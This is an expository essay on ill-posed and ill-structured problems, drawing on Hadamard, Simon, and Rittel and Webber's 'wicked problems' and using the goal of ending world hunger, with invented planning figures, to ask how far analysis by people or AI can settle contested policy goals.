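# The limits of analysis on ill-posed problems such as ending world hunger

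## What an ill-posed problem is

An ill-posed problem has no solution, more than one solution, or a solution that changes greatly when the data change slightly. The term comes from mathematical physics, where it describes equations that a computer cannot solve reliably as they stand. Some requests in public policy raise a related difficulty because they leave so much open that nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. "End world hunger" looks like such a request. Whether a capable enough analyst, human or machine, could answer it depends on whether the difficulty lies in missing facts or in the goal itself.

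Hunger, food insecurity and famine mean different things. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) measures hunger as undernourishment, which means habitually getting too little dietary energy for a normal, active life. Food insecurity is broader, covering anyone who lacks regular access to enough safe and nutritious food. Famine is far narrower. Under the classification that UN agencies use, an area is in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Sustainable Development Goal 2 (SDG 2) commits UN members to end hunger by 2030, with separate targets for food access, malnutrition, farm incomes and sustainability.

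A government can meet one of these standards and miss the others. For example, rations of maize and oil can give every household enough calories but leave the children short of iron. The deadline also matters, since someone who has a year will buy food and hand out cash, while someone who has thirty years may do better with roads, seed and schools. The goal must also specify whether it covers people not yet born and people behind a front line, whom aid workers can reach only at great expense and danger. Reducing hunger can also harm other aims, since cheap grain helps families who buy food but hurts farmers who sell it, and new cropland often replaces forest. The FAO counts hundreds of millions of hungry people, but that figure doesn't determine which standard and deadline to use, whom to include, or how much harm to other aims to accept.

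### Hadamard's conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave the idea of a well-posed problem its first precise form in 1902. Write a problem as A(x) = f, where f is the data, x is the unknown, and A is the rule that turns an unknown into the data it would produce. The problem is well-posed when it meets three conditions:

- Existence: for every possible f there is at least one x with A(x) = f.
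- Uniqueness: no two different values of x produce the same f.
- Stability: the step back from f to x is continuous, so that as the error in the data shrinks to nothing, the error in the solution does too.

TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness* defines a problem as ill-posed if it fails any one of the three conditions for well-posedness. Mathematicians attach Hadamard's name to all three, although Perchik (2005), in *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge*, finds only existence and uniqueness in Hadamard's own definition. In a passage from his 1923 lectures, reproduced in the quotation collection *Jacques Hadamard*, Hadamard calls a problem "correctly set" if its side conditions determine a single solution, which fits Perchik's reading.

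*Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) argues for requiring stability on practical grounds. Measured data contain errors, so a solution is useful only if small errors in the data cause small errors in the solution. The paper illustrates this with an example of Hadamard's. In a common version, an engineer knows the temperature and the heat flow along one edge of a flat plate and wants the temperature inside. If both are exactly zero on the edge, the temperature is zero everywhere. If the edge temperature stays at zero but the heat flow is sin(nx)/n, a faint ripple that gets finer as n increases, the temperature at distance y from the edge becomes sin(nx)·sinh(ny)/n², where sinh(ny) grows exponentially with n. With n = 20, the ripple never exceeds 0.05, which many instruments would miss, yet the computed temperature one unit into the plate peaks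 at about 600,000. Increasing n further makes the ripple fainter and the error at that distance larger.

### Two small examples

School algebra is enough to show the same failures. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, including (10, 0), (4, 6) and (−90, 100), and the equation alone cannot narrow them down. Adding a rule such as "take the smallest" can. If the size of a pair is its distance from (0, 0), the smallest solution is (5, 5). But the rule does not come from the equation, and someone who gives x² twice the weight of y², and so minimises 2x² + y² instead of x² + y², correctly gets (3⅓, 6⅔).

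The other example is a pair of equations with exactly one solution:

x + y = 2
x + 1.001y = 2.001

Subtracting the upper line from the lower leaves 0.001y = 0.001, so y = 1 and x = 1. Changing 2.001 to 2.002, a difference of one part in two thousand, leaves 0.001y = 0.002, and the solution jumps to (0, 2). The two equations describe lines that are almost parallel, so a slight shift in one of them moves the crossing point a long way. Strictly, this system passes Hadamard's test, because it magnifies errors by a fixed factor of about a thousand, and careful enough measurement would keep the error in the solution small. Mathematicians call it ill-conditioned and reserve "ill-posed" for cases like the hot plate, where no fixed factor exists. The distinction makes no practical difference to anyone who has to act on data accurate to three figures. Worse, if the true coefficient is 1 and not 1.001,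 the lines are exactly parallel and there is no solution.

According to TU Berlin, mathematicians regarded ill-posed problems as pathological for almost half a century, until Andrey Tikhonov developed a systematic way of treating them between the 1940s and the 1960s. His method, regularisation, is a more sophisticated version of choosing the smallest solution. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2007) explains that one can often make a solution exist, and make it unique, by widening or narrowing the set of candidates. Restoring stability requires prior information about the solution, for example that it is smooth or that its slope stays within certain bounds. Stronger assumptions give a more precise answer, but they may be false. Almasy used deliberately general assumptions to extract physical constants from particle-decay measurements, and the error on each constant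 was relatively large as a result.

### How far the analogy goes

Something similar happens in policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that one plan would feed 10 million people a year for five years and then lapse, while another would feed nobody for ten years and then 6 million people a year permanently. If we count the years of hunger each plan prevents, the short plan wins over 18 years, by 50 million to 48 million, but the long plan wins over 19 years, by 54 million to 50 million. Extending the horizon by one year reverses the recommendation, even though the plans are the same. An adviser who reports only the winner hides the choice of horizon, which determined the answer just as the rule "take the smallest" did.

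Calling the request to end world hunger ill-posed is partly a figure of speech. Hadamard's conditions apply to a problem that has already been written down, with A, f and the set of candidate solutions all fixed, and nobody has written down such an equation for ending world hunger. Until someone defines success, nobody can ask whether a solution exists or how many there are.

The other difference, which matters more, is whether there is a correct answer to recover. In an example of Perchik's, engineering students learn to compute how far a beam sags under a known load. Recovering the load from the measured sag is ill-posed and much harder, but, as Perchik observes, the load really exists. If a reconstruction of it were wrong, weighing the load would show the error. It is much less clear that a correct trade-off exists between feeding people this year and feeding people in 2050.

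The beam leads Perchik to think that Hadamard was right that physically meaningful problems always have a correct statement, and that ill-posedness is a sign that somebody has stated the problem badly. One could likewise hope that a good analyst would find a precise request behind the vague one to end hunger. For the beam, this hope is at least reasonable, because there is a load that a better statement could describe.

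### Missing facts, missing goals and disagreement

Calling a problem like hunger "too complex" conflates three kinds of difficulty that need different remedies. The two invented plans can illustrate all three.

An adviser may lack facts, lack a specified goal, or face people who disagree about the goal. If the adviser doesn't know whether the short plan would reach 10 million people, or only 4 million because half the trucks never arrive, the remedy is a survey or a trial. If the adviser knows every figure but the minister who asked for advice never gave a time horizon, the adviser can go back and ask, and if the minister had 20 years in mind, that answers the question. If the minister wants results within five years, the farmers' union wants them within thirty, and each side understands the other, neither a survey nor a request for clarification will remove the disagreement. Real disputes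 mix all three problems, and people who disagree about goals often find it more comfortable to argue about the figures.

What further analysis could achieve depends on whether a question is underdetermined or indeterminate, two words that people tend to use loosely. An underdetermined question has an answer, but the available evidence does not single it out. A question is indeterminate when no fact settles it, so further evidence could not answer it either.

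The equation x + y = 10 can stand for either kind of problem. Suppose x and y are the numbers of hungry families in two villages, and a clerk has kept the total but lost the breakdown. The question "how many in the first village?" is then underdetermined. It has a true answer, perhaps 2, which anyone can find by visiting the village. The rule that gave (5, 5) was a guess, and if the answer is 2, it was wrong. Now suppose x and y are tonnes of grain that a relief officer must divide between the villages, with no instruction except to hand out all ten. If nothing else bears on the choice, the question "how many tonnes should the first village get?" is indeterminate, because every split obeys the order. Choosing (5, 5) is now a decision that the villagers may welcome or resent, but visiting the villages can't show it to be false.

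Something else nearly always does bear on the choice. One village may be hungrier, and most people would say that this is a reason to send it more grain, but the officer must still weigh that reason against the other village's claim to equal treatment. The officer's question is underdetermined if there is a correct weight, which a wiser officer could find, and indeterminate if there is none, however wise the officer is. Disagreement alone does not show whether a correct weight exists, since people also disagree about plain matters of fact on which one side is wrong. A determinate answer is one that the facts and the stated goal fix, whether or not anyone knows it. Whether "How do we end world hunger?" has one depends largely on whether the parts of the question that concern values are underdetermined or indeterminate.

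### Analysis systems and the hope that they will end hunger

An analysis system is any organised procedure, run by people or machines, that takes in data and goals and returns a recommendation. An early example is the systems analysis of the 1960s, in which economists and engineers at the RAND Corporation and the US Defense Department compared weapons programmes by cost and effectiveness. President Lyndon Johnson then ordered civilian agencies to plan in a similar way. In the 1970s, computers took over part of the work with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. One of these, MYCIN, recommended treatments for infectious diseases. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) recounts a 1979 comparison in which it did as well as or better than the physicians. MYCIN's designers had fixed its goal in advance, and few patients would have disagreed with that goal.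 Present AI agents accept far looser requests in ordinary language, and they accept "end world hunger" as readily as any other. They then search for data, write and run their own code, and return a plan.

The jacket of a 2005 book by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, describes a merger of human and machine intelligence after which "world hunger and poverty will be solved". Kurzweil uses the same words in *Reinventing Humanity* (2006), where he expects the solution to come from nanotechnology that can make almost any physical product on demand. He is more careful in the body of the 2005 book, where he calls the cloning of animal muscle tissue in factories "a possible solution" to hunger. He says a single animal could supply billions of pounds of meat, and he expects the price to fall as the price of computing has. He grants that politics and conflict make hunger worse, but argues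 that very cheap meat would still have a profound effect on whether people can afford food.

Abundant food would probably help people who are hungry because food is expensive, but it would do less for a town under siege. It would also ease some of the disagreement about goals. Much of the conflict between feeding people now and investing for later comes from a limited budget, and if food cost almost nothing, a government could do both. There would still be conflicts with the interests of farmers who live by selling food and of whoever controls the food factories.

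The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more general version of the hope. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that a superintelligence, a machine whose intellect far exceeds any human's, would bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields". The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this style of reasoning in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. He charged Bostrom with "the assumption that large intelligence entails virtual omnipotence". Davis pointed out that elephants have much larger brains than mice but are not their masters, and that a machine running ten times as fast as another does nothing the slower one could not do in ten times the time. He was not writing about hunger, but his charge applies with some force to a forecast that greater intelligence will overcome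 wars and blockades.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that Bostrom never claimed a machine would be omnipotent. It would not need to be, since humans are far from all-powerful and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. The reply adds that speed matters too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than a human scientist could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. It accepts that a discovery may still have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator, however fast the machine thinks. A harvest or a household survey imposes the same kind of wait.

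MIRI has the stronger case on capability in this exchange, and the progress of AI since 2014 has undercut arguments that rely on the weakness of machines. But Davis and MIRI were arguing about what a machine could achieve once it had a goal, and with hunger we must first decide what the goal is. MIRI's own remark on that problem counts against the strong hope. It is much easier, MIRI notes, to see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles than at ethical questions, where people disagree more about the right answer.

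### The main views

An ill-structured problem is one whose goal, options or test of success are not fully specified at the start. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) argues that machines need no new kind of method for such problems. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called social problems "wicked" because whoever states one has already chosen the kind of solution it will have. Statisticians who work with incomplete data attribute much of the limit on analysis to the evidence, which often supports a range of answers unless assumptions are added to narrow it to one. Moral realists believe that disputes about values have right answers, which a good enough reasoner might find. Their opponents reply that some values share no common scale, or that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Social choice theorists,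 who study how to combine many people's rankings into one, point out that people can disagree in ways that prevent any fair rule from producing a single consistent ranking, even when each person knows exactly what they want. Others look for policies that work tolerably well under many estimates of the facts and many versions of the goal, rather than for a single right answer.

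## The view that capable analysis can solve ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, thought that people and machines already solve ill-structured problems with ordinary methods. He regarded "ill structured" as a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object", for whatever does not fit elsewhere. In 1973 he set out to describe what it contains.

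He used the General Problem Solver, a program he had helped write, as his point of comparison. The program compares the present state of a problem with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks up an operation that tends to reduce it. Before it can start, somebody has to supply the goal, the vocabulary for describing states, the permitted operations, and a table matching operations to differences. Nobody supplies these for hunger, or for most of the problems people are paid to work on.

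### Six conditions for a well-structured problem

Simon thought that a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible. He listed six conditions instead, and called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets them:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. There is a "problem space", a representation that covers the starting state, the goal, and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way.
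3. The problem space also covers the moves between states, including moves that the solver might consider but that the rules forbid.
4. It can hold any knowledge about the problem that the solver is able to acquire.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

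What is practicable depends on who is computing, so a problem can be well structured for one solver and ill structured for another.

Even proving a theorem in formal logic may be an ill-structured problem. It meets the first condition because a mechanical proof checker can test any proposed proof, and the fifth doesn't apply because a proof changes nothing in the outside world. The fourth is harder to meet, because someone who is stuck may step outside the logical system and reason about it, or borrow the pattern of another theorem's proof. If the problem space has to contain every such resource in advance, a theorem that can be proved only with a new idea is ill structured. Simon remarked that ingenuity, whatever it is, generally consists in breaking the fourth condition.

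Chess falls short of being a well-structured problem in other ways. In principle every position has a best move, but no player can search to the end of the game, so a program gives each position an approximate score and picks the move that leads to the highest one, which can still lose. After the opponent replies, often unexpectedly, the program has to analyze the new position and can't take back its earlier move. Simon concluded that chess may be well structured over a single move but is ill structured over a whole game.

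If even logic and chess are not fully well structured, hardly any problem is. Simon wrote that it would be only a slight exaggeration to say there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers". In his account, problems start out ill-structured, and someone puts them into a form that a solver can use.

One could object that the real work is structuring the problem, and that the machine only does the calculations. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell replied that if this were right, a person given several puzzles of the same type would find only the first one hard, since the later ones would need no new structuring. Simon did grant that much of the effort goes into giving problems structure.

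### How an architect gets from a vague brief to a house

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 to get a realistic figure. The architect has no test yet for telling a good design from a bad one, and nobody could list all the options, which range from geodesic domes to walls of ice.

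The psychologist Walter Reitman had studied a similar case, a composer writing a fugue. The composer began with little more than the requirement that the result be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint, meaning one that is not fully specified. The composer filled it in while writing. A fugue needs an exposition, a development and a conclusion. Each of these has its own requirements, as does the thematic material that an exposition needs.

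Simon's architect proceeds in the same way. Thinking of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, thinking of the structure brings to mind supports, roofing and utilities, and thinking of the utilities brings to mind plumbing and heating. The architect then remembers, or finds in a handbook, that the heating must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. Choosing a boiler that can do this is a well-structured problem. At any given moment the architect is working on a well-structured problem of this kind, although designing the house as a whole never becomes one.

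This account has two mechanisms. A conventional problem solver works on the current piece of the problem. A recognition system notices familiar features in the drawings and retrieves related information from memory, such as a new constraint or another option. It can interrupt the problem solver and change the problem. Simon thought the two had to alternate because a mind or computer that handles a few items at a time cannot use everything it knows at once. Even if the architect gathered all the relevant knowledge on the first day, they would still have to look it up piece by piece.

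Organisations also do this, but they rely on different people where an individual would rely on memory. Simon quotes a British official's 1923 account of how the Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords named the speed and armour they wanted, naval constructors drew up rough schemes, and specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signalling then each added their requirements. Late in the process the requirements turned out to conflict, and about fourteen departments met to settle the conflicts.

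A robot moving in the real world adds a further difficulty, because its internal picture of its surroundings is always partly wrong. The picture omits most of the detail, and the robot's predictions of what its actions will do are inexact. Simon answers that the robot can revise the problem each time something surprises it, as the architect does each time he remembers something. He calls the revision "adaptation" if it is short-lived and "learning" if it lasts.

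Simon concluded that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in the size of the store of relevant knowledge. If so, AI would need larger memories and better ways to search them, but no new kind of process.

### A hunger programme on Simon's plan

Suppose a minister gives an adviser $12 million to end hunger in a province of 200,000 people. (The figures are invented.) "End hunger" is an open constraint, so the adviser asks how much food households are short of, and for how long. Surveys suggest a shortfall of half a kilogram of maize per person per day for the six months before the harvest, which comes to 100 tonnes a day and 18,000 tonnes in all. At $500 a tonne delivered, that costs $9 million. Finding the cheapest truck routes from the port is now a well-structured problem that a laptop can solve.

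Then the recognition system interrupts. The adviser notices on the map that the main road crosses a flood plain, remembers what happened in another province, and adds a requirement to store grain on the far side before the rains. A clinic reports that many of the children are anaemic, so the ration must supply iron as well as calories. Like the robot, the adviser meets surprises. Buying maize in local markets pushes up its price, and families who had been coping go short of food. The adviser switches to imported grain for the season, which is adaptation, and permanently changes the estimate of how prices respond to large purchases, which is learning.

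None of this required a complete definition of hunger at the start, which is a strength of Simon's account. A vague goal is a poor reason to do nothing, because vague goals usually become more specific as people work on them.

### "Nothing is a wicked problem"

*Wicked Problems*, a blog post that opens with the claim that "nothing is a wicked problem", puts the same optimism more bluntly. The blogger at first saw wickedness everywhere, even in cooking, where no two ingredients are ever the same, but then decided that real problems only seem wicked. The post argues that when you don't understand a problem, you can measure what you do know and estimate the rest. Rittel and Webber also held that a wicked problem has no stopping rule, a point at which the solver can say that the job is done. The blogger's answer is to make one up. Somebody who can't say how much money is enough, for example,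 can resolve to earn the next ten million and then think again. The post considers even a fake stopping rule good enough in practice.

A government might declare hunger ended once less than 2.5 percent of the population is undernourished. This threshold is arbitrary, but it lets officials plan, spend and check their progress.

Readers who commented on the post were unconvinced. One proposed a different cooking problem: making a single meal for a hall of people, some of them vegetarian, some with allergies, and some set on a particular dish. The cook can decide when to stop cooking, but has no dish that everyone would accept as the answer. The commenter asked how anybody could set an adequate stopping rule while people are in conflict over what the problem is, and added that each model or trial commits its makers further to one version of it. Another comment said that the post's method amounts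 to taming the problem rather than solving it.

The rule "I will know when I get there" works well for the person in the post who is saving money, because the same person sets the rule and lives with the result. A government that stops when 2.5 percent of people are still hungry has set a rule for others, including that 2.5 percent, who are likely to be the hardest to reach. Taming the problem may still be worth doing, since solving a tamed version can feed a great many people. But choosing 2.5 percent over 1 percent, or calories over iron, requires a reason other than the need to stop.

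One commenter suggested that most wicked problems could be solved if we moved to a higher-level problem each time, from prison violence to better government and then to a benevolent superhuman AI. The reply was that this takes a shortcut to the Kingdom of God, where everything will be perfect.

### Acceptable answers and correct ones

Simon explains how a solver reaches an acceptable answer, meaning one that passes the tests the solver applies at the end. The details of his account show that this can be far from finding a correct answer, one singled out by the facts and the stated goal.

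He observes that the order of the steps shapes the product. An architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms. Later decisions break some requirements that the architect had already met, without anyone noticing, and other requirements never come to mind.

The same happens in the invented province. Suppose irrigating every village would cost $10 million. An adviser who begins with food spends $9 million on six months of rations and uses the remaining $3 million to irrigate 30 percent of the villages. An adviser who begins with farming irrigates them all and has $2 million left, enough for 40 days of rations. Both plans stay within the budget, reduce hunger and fit the minister's brief. Whether some families survive may depend on which plan is used, and the plans differ only because each adviser happened to start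 with a different item.

In *A study of how individuals solve complex and ill-structured problems*, Fernandes and Simon (1999) later had architects, engineers, lawyers and doctors from several countries think aloud about hunger in a country. The professions differed in their general strategies and in the outcomes they reached, as Simon's theory predicts, since people with different training have different things in memory to draw on. This finding weakens the hope that competent analysts will converge.

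Still, a lack of convergence doesn't prove that there is no best answer. Two chess programs may choose different moves because they search in a different order, and one of the moves may be worse. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, the psychologist Reed (2015) describes how computers solved checkers, a game with about 500 billion billion possible arrangements of the pieces. For decades, programs could only approximate the best play. In 2007, after hundreds of computers had worked on the proof for nearly two decades, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a program proven never to lose.

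It could do so because the rules of checkers had always defined what counts as losing. Simon says a chess program's problem looks as ill structured as the architect's, and "for exactly the same reasons". I think this is the weakest step in his argument.

The chess program has a definite goal but too little computing power to pursue it perfectly. In the terms used earlier, the best move is underdetermined for a player with limited powers. Parts of the architect's question, however, may be indeterminate, so even with unlimited computing power there may be no fact about what some of the house should be like.

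A defender of Simon could answer that goals are also a kind of information, which the architect gets by talking to the client, and often that is true. Clients can say that they hate stairs, or choose between two sketches if they have never thought about windows. Simon adds that the more distinguished the architect, the less the client is expected to specify, but the client still pays for the house, lives in it and can reject the design. The Admiralty had a Board with the authority to approve a ship, and its departments looked for the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value, which requires some agreement on what a warship is for.

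The adviser in the province can ask the minister to choose between rations and irrigation, and the answer may settle the question for the adviser's job. But the families who would go without one or the other don't work for the minister, and they may reasonably think the minister chose badly. World hunger has no single client to consult.

New information does not reliably correct a bad choice of goal. Simon himself warns that problem solvers tend to fit what they learn to the ideas they already have, so that "the world as perceived is better structured than the raw world outside". For example, an adviser who has defined hunger as a shortage of maize will tend to collect data on maize rather than evidence that the definition is wrong.

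### Whether design differs in kind from solving puzzles

Simon's critics also dispute his claim that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems. Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, points out that two things can differ even when the line between them is hard to draw. He also finds Simon's argument circular. Simon assumes that solvers can deal only with well-structured problems, so he concludes that the architect must have converted the design of the house into a series of them, but he says little about how the conversion works. Because the conversion depends on the architect's memory and interpretation, Dorst doubts that there is one knowable problem at the start for everyone to work on.

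Dorst borrows an example from the design theorist Armand Hatchuel, in which a group of friends meet on a Saturday night. They can find a good film by searching the listings, but to have a party they must first work out what sort of party it will be and how they will decide. Delivering 18,000 tonnes of maize is like finding the film. Ending hunger is more like planning the party, although hunger, unlike a party, has some features that people can't choose, such as the calories a child needs.

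Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, looked for differences between the two kinds of problem in what people say while they work. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, an engineer designed a postal machine for it, and an instructional designer planned a teaching package. Each thought aloud for two to three hours while the experimenter played the client. Goel compared them with two students who had to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. That puzzle has one solution, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, which anyone can check by adding.

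Strict deduction produced 41 percent of the statements in the puzzle sessions and 1.3 percent in the design sessions. Goel attributes the difference to the constraints. The rules of a puzzle define it, so a student who changes them is no longer doing the puzzle. Most design constraints are negotiable, and an architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house is still doing an architect's job. Goel's designers tried to change the brief to suit what they already knew how to do, and they decided for themselves when they had finished, based on taste, professional standards and what the client seemed to expect.

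The percentages come from five people, and the designers were experts while the puzzle solvers were undergraduates, so some of the gap may reflect experience. Goel also concedes that the two activities are hard to tell apart step by step and differ only at a more abstract level. This supports Simon's argument, which was about the steps. But the point about negotiable constraints doesn't depend on the sample, and it matters for hunger. An irrigation engineer who persuades the minister that the province really has a water problem may be offering a valuable insight, or may just be steering the work towards a problem engineers know how to solve.

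Reed, who had worked with Simon in the 1970s, reviewed four decades of such research and largely agreed with him on method. In one puzzle, five missionaries and five cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds three, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. People given a useful halfway goal needed 20 moves on average, compared with 30 for those without one. Designers also break their work into smaller goals, but they return to earlier parts and build on them, while puzzle solvers usually abandon a wrong path. Reed concludes that the same principles apply to all problems, but in different ways as problems become less structured.

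Simon's account relies heavily on memory, but Reed's review describes a drawback. People asked to invent a new toy produced toys that resembled the examples they had seen, even when told to avoid this. Similarly, a planner who has run several food-aid programmes may well propose another one to end world hunger.

Reed also accepts Goel and Peter Pirolli's list of the features of design problems, one of which is that they have better and worse answers but no right or wrong ones. This is compatible with Simon's view of method, since a solver can use the same search techniques whether or not a correct answer exists. Analysis can still do a great deal of good, because a plan that feeds more people at the same cost and harms nobody is better on almost any definition of the goal. The two plans for the province are harder to rank, since each does better on something the other neglects.

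Reed ends by asking whether some ill-structured problems are harder than the ones he reviewed, and he takes candidates from Rittel and Webber. One is crime in the streets, which some people see as a symptom of moral decay and others as a symptom of too little opportunity. People disagree similarly over whether hunger is a symptom of low wages, poor harvests or war.

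## The view that stating the problem already chooses the solution

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that planners make the most important choices when they state a problem, before the formal analysis begins. They would have objected to the first question the adviser in the province asked, which was how much food households are short of. Asking this assumes that hunger is a shortage of food, and the obvious answer to a shortage is to deliver more. An adviser who asked why the same families run out every year might have recommended land reform instead.

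### The failures of 1960s planning

The paper began as a talk in December 1969, at the end of a hard decade for American planners. Earlier planners had paved streets, piped in clean water and built sewers, which most people agreed were needed. By the 1960s, citizens were fighting highway routes, urban renewal schemes and school programmes in the courts and on the streets. Rittel and Webber thought the professions had dealt with the easy problems and moved on to stubborn ones. A new highway, for example, helps commuters but may ruin somebody's neighbourhood. Planners had learned to judge schemes by their efficiency, and people were now questioning whether those schemes were fair.

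The federal government tried to clarify its aims. President Eisenhower's Commission on National Goals reported in 1960, and several similar inquiries followed. The planning system that President Johnson imposed on civilian agencies also required officials to state the outcomes they wanted. Rittel and Webber found a few small successes, but they judged the system terribly difficult, if not impossible, to put into practice.

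Rittel and Webber saw an ideal behind these efforts, in which planning would run continuously and correct itself. The process would search for goals, identify problems, forecast events, invent strategies, simulate their effects, monitor the results, and feed any errors back into the next round. They thought everybody knew such a system was unattainable, and they doubted it was even desirable. In their view, theory was too weak for decent forecasts, human intelligence was not up to the task, and different groups wanted different things. A more capable analyst, human or machine, might forecast better and think harder, but the groups would still want different things, and the difficulty Rittel and Webber considered most basic, defining the problem, would remain.

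### How a definition points to a remedy

Rittel and Webber's main example is poverty. Suppose a planner defines poverty as low income and then asks what causes it. If the cause is a weak national economy, the remedy is growth. If workers lack skills, the remedy is education, and the planner must find out what is wrong with the schools. If poor people are often ill, the remedy is better health services, and if mental health services fail because they lack community centres, the next step is to build some. Each cause the planner names is also something to fix. They conclude that "the problem can't be defined until the solution is found".

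They inferred that nobody can first gather the facts and then look for a solution, the order that systems engineering textbooks recommended. A planner who has never thought of poverty as a matter of health will not collect data on illness. To know in advance every fact that might matter, the planner would need a list of every conceivable solution, which nobody can draw up. Their suggestions for reducing street crime include disarming the police, giving free goods to would-be thieves, and repealing the law against car theft.

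There is also no natural place to stop tracing causes. An analyst can blame hunger on low wages, low wages on poor schooling, and poor schooling on bad government. Rittel and Webber advise tackling a problem at the highest level possible, because success at a lower level can entrench the higher-level problem. Computerising an office, for example, makes it cheaper to run but harder to reorganise. But problems are harder to act on at higher levels, and Rittel and Webber say the choice of level depends on the analyst's self-confidence, not on logic.

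Part of this argument is overstated. A doctor can identify a disease that has no cure, so finding the problem cannot be quite the same as finding the solution. An adviser who learns that labourers are hungry because their wages have fallen behind prices can still recommend higher wages, payment in grain, or sales of cheap rice. Rittel and Webber's weaker claim, that each way of specifying a problem sets the direction in which people look for a treatment, is much easier to defend. It is also close to Simon's account of the architect, who discovers requirements while drawing. Rittel and Webber recommend a similar planning process, in which the participants argue and a picture of the problem and its solution gradually emerges. But their planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, not when a design passes a test, as Simon's solver does.

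Rittel and Webber apply the argument to optimisation models, in which a computer searches for the option that scores best. Somebody must first supply the range of options, the constraints and the measure of performance. They call this step "the wicked part of the problem" and think it probably matters more than the search.

The invented province shows how much the way a problem is set up can decide its solution. The adviser has $12 million to divide between rations, which cost $9 million for six months, and irrigation, which costs $10 million for all the villages. Let r be the share of the six months that the rations cover and v the share of villages with irrigation, so that 9r + 10v ≤ 12 and neither share is above 1. Let the score be r + wv, where w is the value of irrigating every village relative to the value of six months of rations. An extra million dollars adds 1/9 to the score if spent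 on rations and w/10 if spent on irrigation. The best plan therefore funds rations first if w is below 10/9, about 1.11, and irrigation first if w is above it.

The computer selects the plan of the adviser who began with food if w is 1.1, and the plan of the adviser who began with farming if w is 1.2. Each plan is provably optimal for its value of w, but computation can't determine which value is right. The model also has no variable for wages, so a plan it produces can never include raising them, even if low wages are the reason people are hungry.

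### Policies without a rehearsal

Rittel and Webber also argue that planners can learn only so much from experiments and from other cities. A mathematician can try an approach, fail, and start again without harming anyone, but a city cannot easily undo a freeway built as an experiment, and pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. No test of a policy is final, because its consequences keep spreading for years and a late harm may outweigh the early benefits. Experience from elsewhere can also mislead planners. A city planning a subway may look much like San Francisco, but if its people commute differently, San Francisco's solution may not suit it.

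Rittel and Webber's most ambitious claim is that evidence cannot settle which explanation of a social problem is right. They say that in science, a hypothesis that predicts an effect must be rejected if the effect fails to appear. But if a city hires more police to reduce crime and crime keeps rising, supporters of the policy can say that crime would otherwise have risen faster, that an unusual number of criminals arrived, or that it is too soon to tell. Nobody can rerun the years without the extra police. They conclude that the choice of explanation is "arbitrary in the logical sense", and that people pick the one that best fits their intentions.

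Even if this is right, it shows only that such questions are underdetermined, meaning that the evidence cannot settle them. The extra police either reduced crime or did not, although the city may never find out which. Showing that a policy question is indeterminate, meaning that it has no correct answer, requires an argument about values.

### Who answers for a bad plan

Rittel and Webber argue that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false, and that many people are entitled to judge them but nobody has the authority to set the criteria. They recall that a few years earlier, nearly all Americans had favoured full employment, high productivity and plenty of consumer goods as a strategy that would benefit everyone. By 1973, some objected to the pollution that came with it, and others had turned against consumption itself. Rittel and Webber knew of no theory for deciding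 which group was right. They thought experts who claimed to decide on technical grounds were promoting their own vision of the good.

Rittel and Webber also write that planners, unlike scientists, have "no right to be wrong". Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails, provided the colleague followed the rules. But when a planner is wrong, thousands of people may have to live in the housing estate that results.

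The systems theorist C. West Churchman had already reached a harsher conclusion in 1967. His editorial *Wicked Problems* reported on a seminar of Rittel's and gave the term its first printed definition. Churchman criticised operations research, the use of mathematics to run organisations efficiently, because its practitioners would solve the part of a problem they could and leave the rest to the manager. He said that this tames only the growl, so that the problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". He proposed the principle that it is morally wrong to tame part of a wicked problem and not the whole.

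Analysts could reply that they tell the manager what the model leaves out. Churchman thought this a weak defence, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the work is done, even with a caveat. He was probably right about the impression. But under his principle, taken literally, nobody could deliver maize to a starving province until somebody had also dealt with land, wages and war. He ends the editorial by asking, more reasonably, how far analysts must go to make a client understand what they have left untouched. Whatever the answer, an adviser who gave the minister an "optimal" plan without mentioning w would not have done enough.

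### Famine as a loss of means

Famine is a good test of these claims because people long took for granted that famines happen when there is too little food. In *Poverty and Famines*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1981) pointed out that starvation means some people not having enough food, which can happen even when there is enough for everyone.

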